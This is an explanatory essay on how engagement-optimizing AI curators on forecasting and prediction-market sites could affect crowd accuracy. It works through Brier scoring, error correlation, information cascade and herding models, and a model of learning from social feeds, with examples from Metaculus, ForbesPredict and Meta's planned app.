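# Does collective forecasting stay accurate when an engagement-optimizing AI picks the questions?

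## How crowds forecast, and what a curating AI changes

Collective forecasting combines many people's predictions of an event, such as an election result, a product launch or a disease outbreak, into a single forecast called the aggregate. The method works because people's errors partly cancel in the average when they go wrong for different reasons. This cancelling depends on independence, which means that knowing one forecaster's error doesn't help predict another's.

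On social media, AI systems choose much of what each visitor sees, and their operators usually tune them to keep visitors active. The same technique is now reaching forecasting sites. There, such a system, called a curator here, decides which questions each forecaster sees and which of other people's forecasts appear beside them. Each decision can change the aggregate forecast in a different way.

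### Polls and markets

On a forecasting poll, users state probabilities and the site combines them. Metaculus, which the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin founded in 2015, is a large example. Its users answer questions of the form "Will X happen before date Y?", and the site publishes a median that gives recent answers more weight. By August 2024 it held 435,259 forecasts from 12,795 people on 2,018 yes-or-no events, according to *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025). That is about 216 forecasts per event.

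On a prediction market, users trade contracts instead. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) describes the standard contract, which pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance will buy at 62 cents, expecting to gain 8 cents on average, and the purchase raises the price slightly. Traders who think the chance is below 62% sell, which lowers the price. Observers read the price at which buying and selling balance as a probability, so 62 cents means about 62%.

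Traders on the two most popular markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, bet billions of dollars a week. Other sites use points or play money, and Émile Servan-Schreiber, an entrepreneur who has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, thinks they lose little by it. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) rejects the claim that such markets work only because traders have cash at stake, citing an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago. He makes his living from these markets, so he has an interest in the answer, but the absence of cash is still a weak reason to dismiss a site's forecasts.

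Prediction polls are easier to use than prediction markets. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* reports that the team behind a disease-forecasting platform considered both and chose a poll because people with no experience of commodities trading could take part.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

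*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts Metaculus's score on past questions at 0.107 to 0.126. For a sense of scale, a forecaster who always gave exactly the right probability would score about the same on events that each had a 12 to 15% chance of happening. Even that forecaster cannot reach zero, because chance remains. If an event has true probability q, a forecast p earns on average

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

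and only the first term reflects skill. The second is largest for toss-ups, at 0.25, and falls to about 0.05 for events with a 5% chance. A site can therefore improve its average Brier score by asking easier questions, and a curator with a taste for close contests will make the same crowd look worse. Comparisons between sites, or between one site's years, mean little unless the questions are alike.

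Calibration, a different property, is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Dickerson and four colleagues tested it on about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money market. According to their abstract, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, although finer analysis showed consistent over- or underestimation in some "highly consequential areas". The researchers add in the abstract of the preprint, *The knowability of the future*, that good calibration appears early, while information is still scarce.

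This is strong evidence that large crowds can forecast well, but calibration alone is a low bar. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance in every game. Half the teams win, so its calibration is perfect, and nobody learns anything from it. A rival market that declares each team a certain winner or certain loser and misses 1% of games is slightly less well calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score registers the difference. It splits into three parts:

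Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. Decker's first market scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the second scores 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01.

Measured calibration also depends on which questions are in the sample. Suppose that in 2024 a researcher collects all resolved questions, including some of the form "Will X happen by 2030?" Those can have resolved already only if X happened, so the sample contains too many events that occurred, and the forecasts look too low. In the Metaculus data, only 35 of the 2,018 events (1.7%) were of this kind, but they visibly changed the calibration curve. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* raises a related problem, that pooling subjects such as politics and sport can hide large differences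 between them. A curator that changes the mix of subjects would shift the pooled figure even if nobody's forecasting changed.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

Suppose n people forecast the same thing, and each forecast equals the right answer plus an error. When the forecast is a probability, the right answer is the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give. Each error has variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent.

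The variance of an average of n errors is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of size s² and n(n − 1) covariances of size rs², so

variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As the crowd grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks toward zero and r stays the same. With 1,000 forecasters and r = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.0009 = 0.1009. For ten fully independent forecasters it would be 1/10 = 0.1, so the thousand do about as well as those ten.

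Put in percentage points, if a typical person is off by 20, the average of 1,000 independent forecasts is typically off by 0.6. With r = 0.1 it is off by 6.4, and recruiting another 99,000 people barely helps. In general the effective size of a crowd, meaning the number of independent forecasters who would do as well, is n / [1 + (n − 1)r]:

| Correlation r | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters | 100,000 forecasters |
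|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The value 0.1 is only illustrative, and r surely differs from question to question. People's errors correlate because they read the same newspapers, trust the same opinion poll, or ask the same AI model for advice. In a large crowd, a small change in r affects the effective size more than a large change in headcount. Halving r from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly doubles the effective size, while doubling the crowd from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 9.91 to 9.96.

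Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If all forecasts run too high by b, so does their mean, and its expected squared error is b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. A well-known example in betting markets is the favorite-longshot bias, in which bettors overpay for unlikely outcomes relative to likely ones.

The formula gives everyone equal weight, roughly as a poll does, while a market gives more weight to those who stake more. If person i has weight wᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the term 1/n becomes the sum of the squared weights, which is always at least as large. Concentrating the weight would therefore reduce accuracy if everyone forecast equally well, but some people forecast better than others. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), which covers research by Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors, reports that about 3% of traders produce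 the accuracy of the prices. On this account, the rest mostly supply the money that the accurate traders win. A curator's effect on a market's accuracy may therefore depend less on how many people it sends to a question than on whether that small minority is among them.

### Diversity and error

A second piece of arithmetic, the diversity prediction theorem, concerns a single question and needs no assumptions about correlation. For forecasts x₁ to xₙ with mean m, and an outcome y,

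(m − y)² = average of (xᵢ − y)² − average of (xᵢ − m)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the forecasts, measured as their variance. This follows from writing xᵢ − y as (xᵢ − m) + (m − y), where xᵢ is an individual forecast, m is the mean forecast and y is the outcome, then squaring and averaging. The cross terms sum to zero because deviations from a mean always do. When y is 0 or 1, the crowd's squared error is its Brier score. The identity is exact when the crowd's forecast is the mean, but only approximate when it is a median or a market price.

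It is tempting to conclude that anything that makes forecasts more alike must hurt the crowd. Consider three people who put an event at 50%, 70% and 90%, and suppose it happens. They then talk, and all settle on one number:

| Forecasts | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 70%, 90% (before talking) | 0.117 | 0.027 | 0.090 |
| All move to 70% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
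| All move to 90% | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| All move to 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

Diversity falls to zero in all three cases. The crowd ends up no worse in one, much better in another and much worse in the last, depending on where the mean goes.

The same point holds over many questions. If people share no bias, the expected individual error is s² and the expected diversity is s²(1 − r)(1 − 1/n). Diversity can fall because r rises, which makes the aggregate less accurate, or because s² falls, which means individuals are more accurate. Herding, the movement of one's forecast toward other people's for whatever reason, tends to raise r and lower s². Suppose 1,000 people have s² = 0.04 and r = 0.1, which gives a diversity of 0.036 and an expected crowd error of 0.0040. If seeing one another's forecasts lowers s² to 0.02 and raises r to 0.15, diversity drops by more than half, to 0.017, and the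 crowd's expected error falls to 0.0030. If it lowers s² only to 0.03 and raises r to 0.2, diversity drops less, to 0.024, but the crowd's expected error rises to 0.0060. An experimenter who sees forecasts bunch together therefore learns little about whether the crowd has become less accurate until the outcomes are known.

### Ranking for engagement

Engagement optimization means ranking items by how likely users are to click, reply, bet or return. A typical system logs what each user did with past items and trains a model to predict what the user will do with new ones. It then scores every candidate, for example by

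score = w₁P(click) + w₂P(reply) + w₃P(bet) + w₄P(return),

and puts the highest scores at the top. The operator picks the weights. What users do with the ranked list becomes training data for the next one. Accuracy has no place in the score unless the operator adds a term for it or unless accurate forecasting happens to go along with clicking and betting.

ForbesPredict, a prediction game that *Forbes* announced in early 2026, is a clear example of a forecasting product designed for engagement. Readers see a question in a box beside an article, state how strongly they think the event will or won't happen, and win tokens that have no cash value. Digiday's *Forbes tests prediction platform as engagement strategies move past search* reports that the publisher wants to depend less on search engines, whose referrals are shrinking, and that its "gold standard" measure of success will be daily active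 users. To bring readers back to the site, *Forbes* sends them emails, text messages and notifications about how their predictions are faring.

Nina Gould, Forbes's chief innovation officer, gave a longer list of measures in MediaPost's *Challenging the Live Audience*. It includes session length, pages per session, repeat visits, the ratio of daily to monthly users, time to first action and actions per session, but not the accuracy of the crowd's forecast. Individual accuracy does earn tokens and status, so players have some incentive to forecast well. Neither interview describes an AI curator. Forbes planned to test which articles should carry the box, starting with breaking news.

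Manifold, a site whose forecasts people use, has personalized its list of questions and offers users a "For You" ordering. A code change from May 2022 added an early version, a feed that servers compute for each user and refresh every hour (Manifold Markets, 2022). The code records which questions a user has viewed and when each question last drew a bet or a comment. It recommends questions using tf-idf, an old text-matching method that gives the most weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others. New users get the week's top markets. The early version is much simpler than a modern recommender, and the present ordering may work differently, but the early version has the basic elements of engagement ranking.

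### The curator's choice of questions

The most fully described plan for an AI curator of forecasts comes from Meta. In 2020 the company released Forecast, an app in which people predicted future events, including the course of the pandemic. Meta closed the app two years later because of "the operational cost of manual question curation", according to internal documents that NPR obtained and Allyn (2026) reported on in June in *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show*.

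The same documents describe a rebuilt app in which AI takes over that work. Llama, Meta's language model, would write yes-or-no questions from trending topics. Meta's AI would make "personalized market recommendations" to each user and resolve the questions (rule on whether the events had happened) in "near real-time". Users would bet a daily allotment of play money. Employees called the project Arena. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Building Prediction Market App That Wouldn’t Wager Money* (2026) quotes no one by name, but cites a person familiar with the project as saying it would give people a place to interact around live events such as sports and politics.

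By November 2026 Meta's staff were testing an app called Takes. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta begins internal tests of prediction markets app*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that users stake points called "cred" and raise their standing by betting accurately. TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026) says the app was formerly called Arena and gives two of its questions: whether Tim Cook, formerly of Apple, would become head of Nvidia, and who would win that Friday's *Jeopardy!* TechSpot mentions no AI that writes, recommends or resolves questions. The June plan included those functions, but whether Takes has them is not publicly known. Meta had not yet decided to release the app.

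If a company did build the planned version, its curator would fully control which questions exist and who sees each one. The variance formula gives a sense of how much the choice of who sees each question can matter. If 1,000 people forecast a popular question and 5 forecast an obscure one, with r = 0.1 on both, the variance of the mean is 0.101s² on the popular question and 0.28s² on the obscure one. Moving 50 people from the popular question to the obscure one leaves the first at 0.101s² to three decimals and lowers the second to 0.116s². A ranking that favors already popular questions therefore wastes a good deal of forecasting, because the last few hundred people on a busy question add almost nothing.

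The argument assumes that the 50 people know as much about the obscure question as the 5 who found it themselves, which may be false. Engagement ranking may help here, since people often know most about what interests them. But enthusiasts also tend to read the same sources, so their errors are more correlated. Fifty general users with s² = 0.04 and r = 0.1 give an average with variance 0.0047. Fifty enthusiasts with half the individual variance and twice the correlation give 0.0043, so the two effects nearly offset each other. Any bias the enthusiasts share adds to this error. For example, a team's fans may know all about its injuries and still overrate its chances.

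If an AI resolved the questions and got one in twenty wrong, a person who gave 100% to a series of events that were certain to happen would score 0.05 on average instead of 0. Regular users would then have reason to forecast the AI's ruling rather than the event.

### The curator's display of other people's forecasts

Question selection changes which questions each person forecasts. Social information also changes the forecasts people make. It is any display of what others have forecast, including averages, prices, lists of individual predictions and comments.

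Sites differ in when they show users the crowd's forecast. A market shows its price from the start, but traders have a reason to resist it, because someone who agrees with the price can't expect to profit from trading. A poll can hide the crowd's forecast until the user has made their own, as the disease-forecasting platform did.

ForbesPredict shows the collective view in real time, according to InPublishing's *Forbes launches ForbesPredict*, and Gould told MediaPost that readers can adjust their position "as group sentiment shifts". Readers can also buy the crowd's estimate before they predict. 404 Media's *Forbes Prediction Market Gamifies Story About Mass Shooting of 8 Children* reported that a prediction cost 100 tokens and a "hint" cost 10. The hint on whether President Trump would pardon Ghislaine Maxwell gave the users' estimate, 61%, and a reason for it. A reader who buys the hint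 no longer makes an independent forecast on that question, and the site then adds the reader's prediction to the average that influenced it.

A simple model separates the harmless part of this influence from the harmful part. Suppose each person sees a displayed figure d and moves a fraction w of the way toward it, so that a private forecast xᵢ becomes (1 − w)xᵢ + wd. The crowd's mean then goes from m to m + w(d − m). If d is the true average of the private forecasts, m, the mean does not move, although the diversity of the forecasts falls to (1 − w)² times its original value.

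A curator that optimizes for engagement has no reason to show the true average. It may show the comment that drew the most replies, or the forecasts of people a user tends to follow. Suppose it shows everyone a forecast 20 points above the private average, and people move 30% of the way toward it. The aggregate then rises by 6 points, however large the crowd is. That helps if the private average was too low and hurts if it was too high. In this model, everyone forecasts once and at the same moment. On a real site people arrive in sequence, so early forecasts affect what later users see. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

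## Models of people who learn by watching each other

Fully rational people can start an information cascade and copy one another into a wrong answer, even when their combined evidence would easily give them the right one. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed this independently.

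### The cascade model

The version by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch is the easier one to calculate. In it, people choose whether to adopt a behavior, but the mathematics is the same if they answer a yes-or-no question. They answer one at a time, in a fixed order that everyone knows. At the start, yes and no are equally likely. Each person privately receives one piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the right answer with probability p, where 1/2 < p < 1. Given the true answer, the signals are independent. Each person sees all earlier answers but no earlier signals. Everyone earns the same reward for a correct answer, and anyone who finds yes and no equally likely tosses a coin.

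Take p = 0.6, and call the first four people Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev. Ada has only her own signal, so she follows it, and Ben can work out her signal from her answer. Suppose Ada said yes. If Ben's signal also points to yes, he says yes. If it points to no, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose Ada and Ben have both said yes, and Cleo's signal points to no. Cleo knows that Ada's signal pointed to yes. Ben's probably did too, though he may have tossed a coin. If the true answer is yes, the chance that both say yes is p[p + (1 − p)/2] = 0.48. If it is no, the chance is (1 − p)[(1 − p) + p/2] = 0.28. Cleo's own signal is less likely under yes than under no, by a factor of 0.4/0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies these ratios to give the odds on yes:

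(0.48 / 0.28) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.14,

which is a probability of 53%. Cleo says yes, against her own evidence. For general p the probability is (1 + p)/3, which is above one half whenever p is.

Cleo would have said yes whatever her signal was, so Dev learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position she was, so he also says yes whatever his signal is, and so does everyone after him. If Ada and Ben had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out, and Cleo and Dev would have started where Ada and Ben did.

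### How often the crowd ends up wrong

After two people, the chance of a correct cascade is 0.48, of a wrong one 0.28, and of none yet 0.24. Each later pair faces the same chances, so the probability that ten people pass without a cascade is 0.24⁵, less than one in a thousand. In the long run the crowd settles on the right answer with probability 0.48/(0.48 + 0.28) = 0.63. The general formula is

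P(correct cascade) = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

A person who ignored everyone else would be right 60% of the time, so watching others adds only three percentage points. If 101 people each followed their own signal instead, their majority answer would be right about 98% of the time.

The probability of a correct cascade depends somewhat on the coin toss. *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025) assumes instead that undecided people follow their own signal. Ben's answer then always matches his signal, and the probability becomes p²/[p² + (1 − p)²].

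| Accuracy of each signal | Cascade, coin toss when undecided | Cascade, own signal when undecided | Majority of 101 independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 84% |
| 60% | 63% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 75% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 86% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The improvement in the middle column depends on exact ties. Wu and colleagues also consider a signal that is slightly more accurate when the true answer is no than when it is yes. Ties then almost never happen, and at an accuracy of about 70% the chance of a correct cascade drops from 84% back to 75%. The coin-toss column is therefore the safer guide.

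In a starker example from Banerjee, a hundred people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and the starting odds favor A, 51% to 49%. Ninety-nine people have signals favoring B, but the one person whose signal favors A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels the first person's, so she goes by the starting odds and picks A. The third person learns nothing from her choice, and all hundred end up at A. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have chosen B and so would everyone after. Banerjee uses "herd externality" for this harm to later people, who have less to learn from when each person makes the best choice for herself.

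As one remedy, Banerjee proposes stopping the first people in line from seeing one another's choices. In the example with p = 0.6, if the first 101 people answered privately and the site then published the count, everyone after them would be correct about 98% of the time. *Learning from Viral Information* (Dasaratha and He, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about social media feeds that select what people see.

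### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade of a million people contains little more evidence than the two answers that started it, so a small amount of public news can end it. Suppose Ada and Ben have said yes, a million people have copied them, and then everyone sees a public signal for no that is only 55% accurate, which is less accurate than any one person's private signal. The next person whose private signal points to no now puts the chance of yes at 48% and says no, so answers start to carry information again.

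Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch calculated how much public information helps. With p = 0.75, the crowd is in the correct cascade 81% of the time when no public information arrives. The figure rises to 86% if an average of one public signal arrives per thousand people, and to 98% with ten per thousand. An election forecast gets public news nearly every day, so a cascade there would probably not last long, but a question about an obscure regulation may get no news until the day it resolves.

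A crowd can switch its choice just because people suspect that the right answer has changed. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, describe a case in which there is a 10% chance that the right answer is redrawn at random just before the 101st person chooses. Because the redraw can give the same answer again, the answer changes with probability 5%, but the crowd switches with probability a little over 9%.

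The order in which people arrive matters too, and a slightly less accurate first forecaster can make the crowd more accurate. If Ada's accuracy is 61% and everyone else's is 60%, Ben copies her even when his signal disagrees, so does everyone else, and the crowd is right 61% of the time. If Ada's accuracy is 59%, Ben follows his own signal, the next people have two signals to go on, and the crowd ends up right about 66% of the time. According to the survey, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the juniors from copying their seniors. A forecasting site that shows its star forecasters' predictions first does the opposite, though it may still gain if the stars are far better than everyone else.

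### Rare but strong evidence

In the model so far, everyone's evidence is equally weak. Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied other kinds of signals and found that the crucial property is whether there is a limit to how sure a person's own evidence can make them. Economists call signals with such a limit bounded.

Suppose the signal is a number s between 0 and 1. If its probability density is 1/2 + s when the answer is yes and 3/2 − s when it is no, the strongest signal for yes, s = 1, is three times as likely under yes as under no. Someone who starts at even odds can therefore become at most 75% sure from their own signal. If the densities are instead 2s and 2 − 2s, a person who starts at even odds and draws s assigns yes a probability of s. A few people will then be 99% or 99.9% sure, and the signals are unbounded.

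The crowd can settle permanently on the wrong answer if signals are bounded, but it eventually settles on the right one if they are unbounded. Suppose signals are unbounded and the crowd's belief stopped moving at 90% yes. Some fixed fraction of people would still have evidence strong enough to make them say no, and that fraction would be larger if the truth were no. Later arrivals would learn the truth from how often people said no, so the belief could not have stopped at 90%.

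This theorem offers limited reassurance, because the learning can be extremely slow and no data set can distinguish very strong, very rare signals from signals that do not exist. It is most useful as a reminder of who can correct a crowd. Some people know a company's product schedule, and one of them could overturn a mistaken consensus about whether the product will ship by June. Nobody has that kind of evidence about whether a large earthquake will strike by June.

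Smith and Sørensen also let people have different preferences, which can lead to what they call confounded learning. Beliefs settle at a point where nobody can learn anything decisive from past choices, and each type of person keeps splitting between the two options forever. Betting sites also have users with different aims, such as fans who bet on their own team for pleasure, and an observer who sees only the bets can't easily tell loyalty from information.

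*Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, a later paper in this line, traces the emphasis on signal strength to the habit of modeling only two possible states of the world. The simpler theory applies to yes-or-no questions, which need only two states, but for a question like "Which of eight parties will lead the next government?" people's preferences matter as well as their information.

### Finely graded answers

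A yes-or-no answer reduces a person's belief to one of two values, so later people can't see the rest of what that person knows. *On the convergence of informational cascades* (Lee, 1993) shows that wrong cascades are always possible when people can choose only from separate options. If people can choose any point on a continuous scale, and small changes in belief lead to small changes in choice, later people can infer the evidence behind each choice and cascades disappear.

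A forecasting poll asks for a probability, so it is much closer to the second situation. If Ada's signal points to yes, she forecasts 60%. Ben then forecasts 69% if his signal agrees with hers and 50% if it does not, so Cleo can infer his signal from his forecast and no evidence is lost. By the 101st person, typical evidence would support a forecast above 99.9% for the correct answer, compared with a 63% chance of being right in the yes-or-no version.

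The reward has to fit, though. Banerjee's main model allows people to choose any point on a line, and herds still form, because only the exact right point pays. Someone who thinks an earlier person may have hit it gains nothing from choosing a point nearby. In this model each person has a signal with probability α, and the signal is right with probability β. The chance that nobody ever finds the right point, however large the crowd, is

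(1 − α)(1 − β) / [1 − α(1 − β)],

which is one third when α and β are both one half. If the same people chose without looking at each other, someone in a large crowd would be almost certain to find it. Banerjee contrasts this with a model in which people pay a penalty equal to the squared distance between their guess and the truth. Guesses there converge on the truth. The Brier score is a penalty of this kind.

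Real polls round forecasts, and rounding can bring cascades back. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues gives an example with a squared penalty, signals that are 70% accurate, and permitted forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%. The first person's belief is either 70% or 30%, depending on her signal. The average penalty is 0.3 for choosing the nearer extreme and 0.25 for choosing 50%, so she chooses 50% whatever her signal. Everyone after her does the same, and nobody learns anything from the others. If only 0% and 100% were permitted, she would at least reveal her signal. The crowd does better still with five permitted forecasts.

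Whole percentages are precise enough for most forecasts, but not for those near 0% or 100%. For example, if earlier forecasts justify a 99% belief in yes, a newcomer whose signal is 60% accurate should move to 99.3% if it points to yes and 98.5% if it points to no. Both round to 99%, so she enters the same forecast either way. This is a true cascade, but a mild one, because a crowd is rarely wrong when the evidence justifies 99%. It is more worrying if the 99% came from something other than evidence.

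### Markets with moving prices

The price in a prediction market prevents cascades, even though traders can only buy or sell each contract. Suppose the price always equals the probability that past trades justify. Ada's signal points to yes, so she buys at 50 cents, and the price rises to 60. Ben's signal also points to yes, so he buys, and the price rises to 69. Cleo's signal points to no. Given all three signals, she thinks the contract is worth 60 cents. In the original model she would say yes, because yes is still more likely. In the market she sells, because 60 is less than 69. Her trade reveals her signal to the others, and the price falls back to 60.

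In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) proved that price adjustment prevents herding when traders are uncertain only about how an event affects the asset's value. If traders are also unsure whether the event has happened, they may herd, but this need not distort the price, because the market gives less weight to trades made during the herding. Avery and Zemsky found that if traders also don't know how well informed other traders are, herding can significantly distort the price for a short time. This last kind of uncertainty seems common on prediction markets, where most traders are anonymous. *Informational cascades in financial economics* (Romano) reviews other mechanisms that can produce cascades in financial markets.

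Trading costs act much like rounding. At a price of 97 cents, a trader whose signal is 60% accurate thinks the contract is worth either 98.0 or 95.6 cents, depending on the signal. If a trade costs 2 cents in fees and spread, she stays out either way, and the price never reflects her evidence.

None of this protects a site that has no adjusting price. An app that asked only for a yes or a no, paid the same points for every correct answer and displayed the running split would reproduce the 1992 model almost exactly. Users would not need to see the whole sequence of answers because, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch note, the difference between the number of yeses and the number of noes is all the information they need from it.

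### Copying, herding and justified updating

Economists use "herd" and "cascade" inconsistently. Banerjee uses "herd behavior" for what Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch called a cascade in the same year, 1992. Lee uses "cascade" whenever the sequence of actions converges, whether or not it converges on the right action. The later revision of the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues defines the term more narrowly, so that a person is in a cascade if their best choice doesn't depend on their own signal.

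Under that definition, everyone in a crowd can do the same thing without a cascade. When signals are unbounded, everyone eventually gives the same answer, but each person would have answered differently given strong enough contrary evidence. The survey calls this a herd. In the wider sense, herding is any movement toward other people's forecasts, which includes herds, cascades and much else.

Much of that movement is justified. Suppose Ben's evidence supports 60%, and he sees that Ada also forecasts 60% from independent evidence. He should then forecast 69%. If both had based their forecasts on the same article, he should stay at 60%. Neither case is a cascade, because Ben would have given a lower number if his own evidence had pointed the other way.

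If two people both forecast 60%, they may have relied on the same article or on independent evidence, and a record of their forecasts does not show which. Experimenters can learn more by asking people directly what they believe, as Kariv (2004) did in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*.

Justified updating also changes the best way to combine forecasts. If everyone reads earlier forecasts correctly and adds their own evidence, the latest forecast contains all the evidence so far, and averaging it with earlier ones makes it worse. A site whose users update this way should give recent forecasts nearly all the weight, whereas a site with private forecasts should use all of them.

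### Counting the same evidence twice

Interpreting earlier forecasts correctly is hard because it requires knowing which forecasts each forecaster had already seen. The survey describes a model by Eyster and Rabin in which people skip this step and treat every earlier forecast as if it were based on independent evidence.

Independent pieces of evidence add up when they are expressed as the logarithm of the odds. Suppose Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dev have evidence a, b, c and d. Ada reports a. Ben reports a + b. Cleo adds both their reports to her own evidence and gets 2a + b + c. Dev adds all three reports to his and gets 4a + 2b + c + d. From Cleo on, each new person doubles the weight on Ada's evidence. By the tenth forecast it has a weight of 256, equal to that of the other nine people's evidence combined.

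Suppose each signal is 60% accurate, Ada's and Ben's point to yes, and Cleo's and Dev's point to no. The correct forecast is 50%, but Dev's is 84%. If the four had forecast in the opposite order, the last forecast would have been 16%. Reporting exact probabilities doesn't prevent this error, because it comes from how people interpret each other's forecasts. The error can also make a crowd both wrong and very confident. That can't happen in the cascade model, because a rational person in a cascade knows that it rests on little evidence.

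In a model by Aislinn Bohren, also described in the survey, some people see earlier choices and others don't, and people estimate how common each type is. If the estimate is about right, those who see earlier choices eventually learn the truth. If they greatly underestimate how much others copy, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they greatly overestimate it, their beliefs fluctuate forever. A forecasting site could reduce both errors by showing how many of the displayed forecasts people made before seeing the crowd's.

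Overconfidence can be useful in these models. People who overrate their own evidence follow it when they ought to copy others, so later people can learn from their choices.

### What the scoring rule does

Banerjee considered several changes to the reward. If the first person to find the right option earns more than later ones, people stick to their own evidence for longer, but even informed people join a group once it is large enough. A heavy penalty for following others to a wrong option would stop people from following unless they were certain. Rewards that grow with the number of people who chose the same option make herding worse.

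Brier scoring gives people a reason to report what they really believe, including what they have learned from others, but much less reason to find out anything new. Suppose the crowd correctly forecasts 60%, and a user could do research that gives her one more signal with 60% accuracy. The research would improve her expected Brier score by 0.009. If the crowd correctly forecast 95%, the same research would improve it by only 0.0004, about 25 times less. If the research takes an hour, she will probably copy the crowd's forecast instead. The survey reports that in the yes-or-no model, if getting a signal takes any time or money at all, the first person gets at most one and everyone else copies.

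A site can score users on how much they beat the crowd's forecast. Someone who copies the crowd then scores exactly zero, so a user can't climb a leaderboard by copying it on a thousand easy questions. Someone whose belief b differs from the crowd's forecast c expects to gain (b − c)². The gain from research is the same as before, since the user can't control the crowd's score. A prize for first place alone would discourage copying more, but it would also tempt people who are behind to exaggerate their forecasts.

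Charging people to see the crowd's forecast is another way to limit copying. In a model by Song that the survey covers, a moderate fee can improve learning because people with strong evidence don't pay and instead act on what they know, which helps those who come later. If the fee is too high, nobody looks and nobody learns from anyone. By this reasoning, the 10 tokens that ForbesPredict charges for a hint may make the crowd more accurate than showing everyone the estimate for free would.

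## Models of a platform that decides what people see

In the cascade models, people see all earlier answers, or a price or count that summarizes them. A feed shows each visitor only a few items out of thousands, and the rule that picks those items affects what the crowd learns. Dasaratha and He built a model of this kind of feed in which everyone is rational and wants to be right.

### Learning from a feed

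A question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and people arrive one at a time. Each person has one item of evidence, such as a news story, which points to the right answer with a probability q above one half. Each item enters a shared pool with a popularity score of 1.

The platform shows each newcomer K items from the pool and draws each one separately. With probability λ, the virality weight, it draws an item in proportion to its popularity score. Otherwise, all items are equally likely. The newcomer then endorses exactly C of the K items, for example by upvoting them, and each endorsed item gains a point. She earns a reward for every endorsed item that points to the right answer. She knows the platform's rule, but not the items' scores or ages, or how many people came before her.

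Let x be the share of all popularity points that correct items hold. The chance that an item in the feed is correct is then

λx + (1 − λ)q.

In one case that Dasaratha and He simulated, q = 0.55, K = 8, C = 3 and λ = 0.8. If x is 86.5%, about 80% of the items in the feed are correct. Visitors back the side with more items in their sample, or the side their own evidence favors if the sample is evenly split, so 97% of them endorse three correct items. Each visitor adds four points to the pool, three by endorsing and one with her own item. On average, 3 × 0.97 + 0.55 = 3.46 of the four points go to correct items, which is 86.5%, so x does not change. Dasaratha and He call this an informative steady state.

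Suppose x is 23.6%. Only 30% of the items in the feed are then correct, and 13% of visitors endorse the correct side. Correct items gain 3 × 0.13 + 0.55 = 0.94 of every four points, which is again 23.6%. This steady state is misleading because most items in the pool point to the right answer, but most of the items people see do not.

The crowd is stuck, but this isn't a cascade, because about 13% of visitors see an evenly split sample and go by their own evidence. Every newcomer's evidence enters the pool, and after 1,000 visitors a plain count of the items would favor the right answer with probability above 99.9%. A site would therefore do well by aggregating private forecasts, even while its feed misled nearly everyone, but not by aggregating what people believed after reading the feed.

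### The critical virality weight

Showing popular items more often helps up to a point. If the platform draws all eight items at random, 55% of them are correct, and correct items end up with about 60% of the points. Increasing λ to just below 0.78 raises that share to 86%. The share cannot exceed 89%, because visitors' own items are only 55% accurate. A popular item is better evidence than a random one because each person who endorsed it had seen their own set of eight items. With λ just below 0.78, a visitor who sees five items for yes and three for no can be 94% sure of yes.

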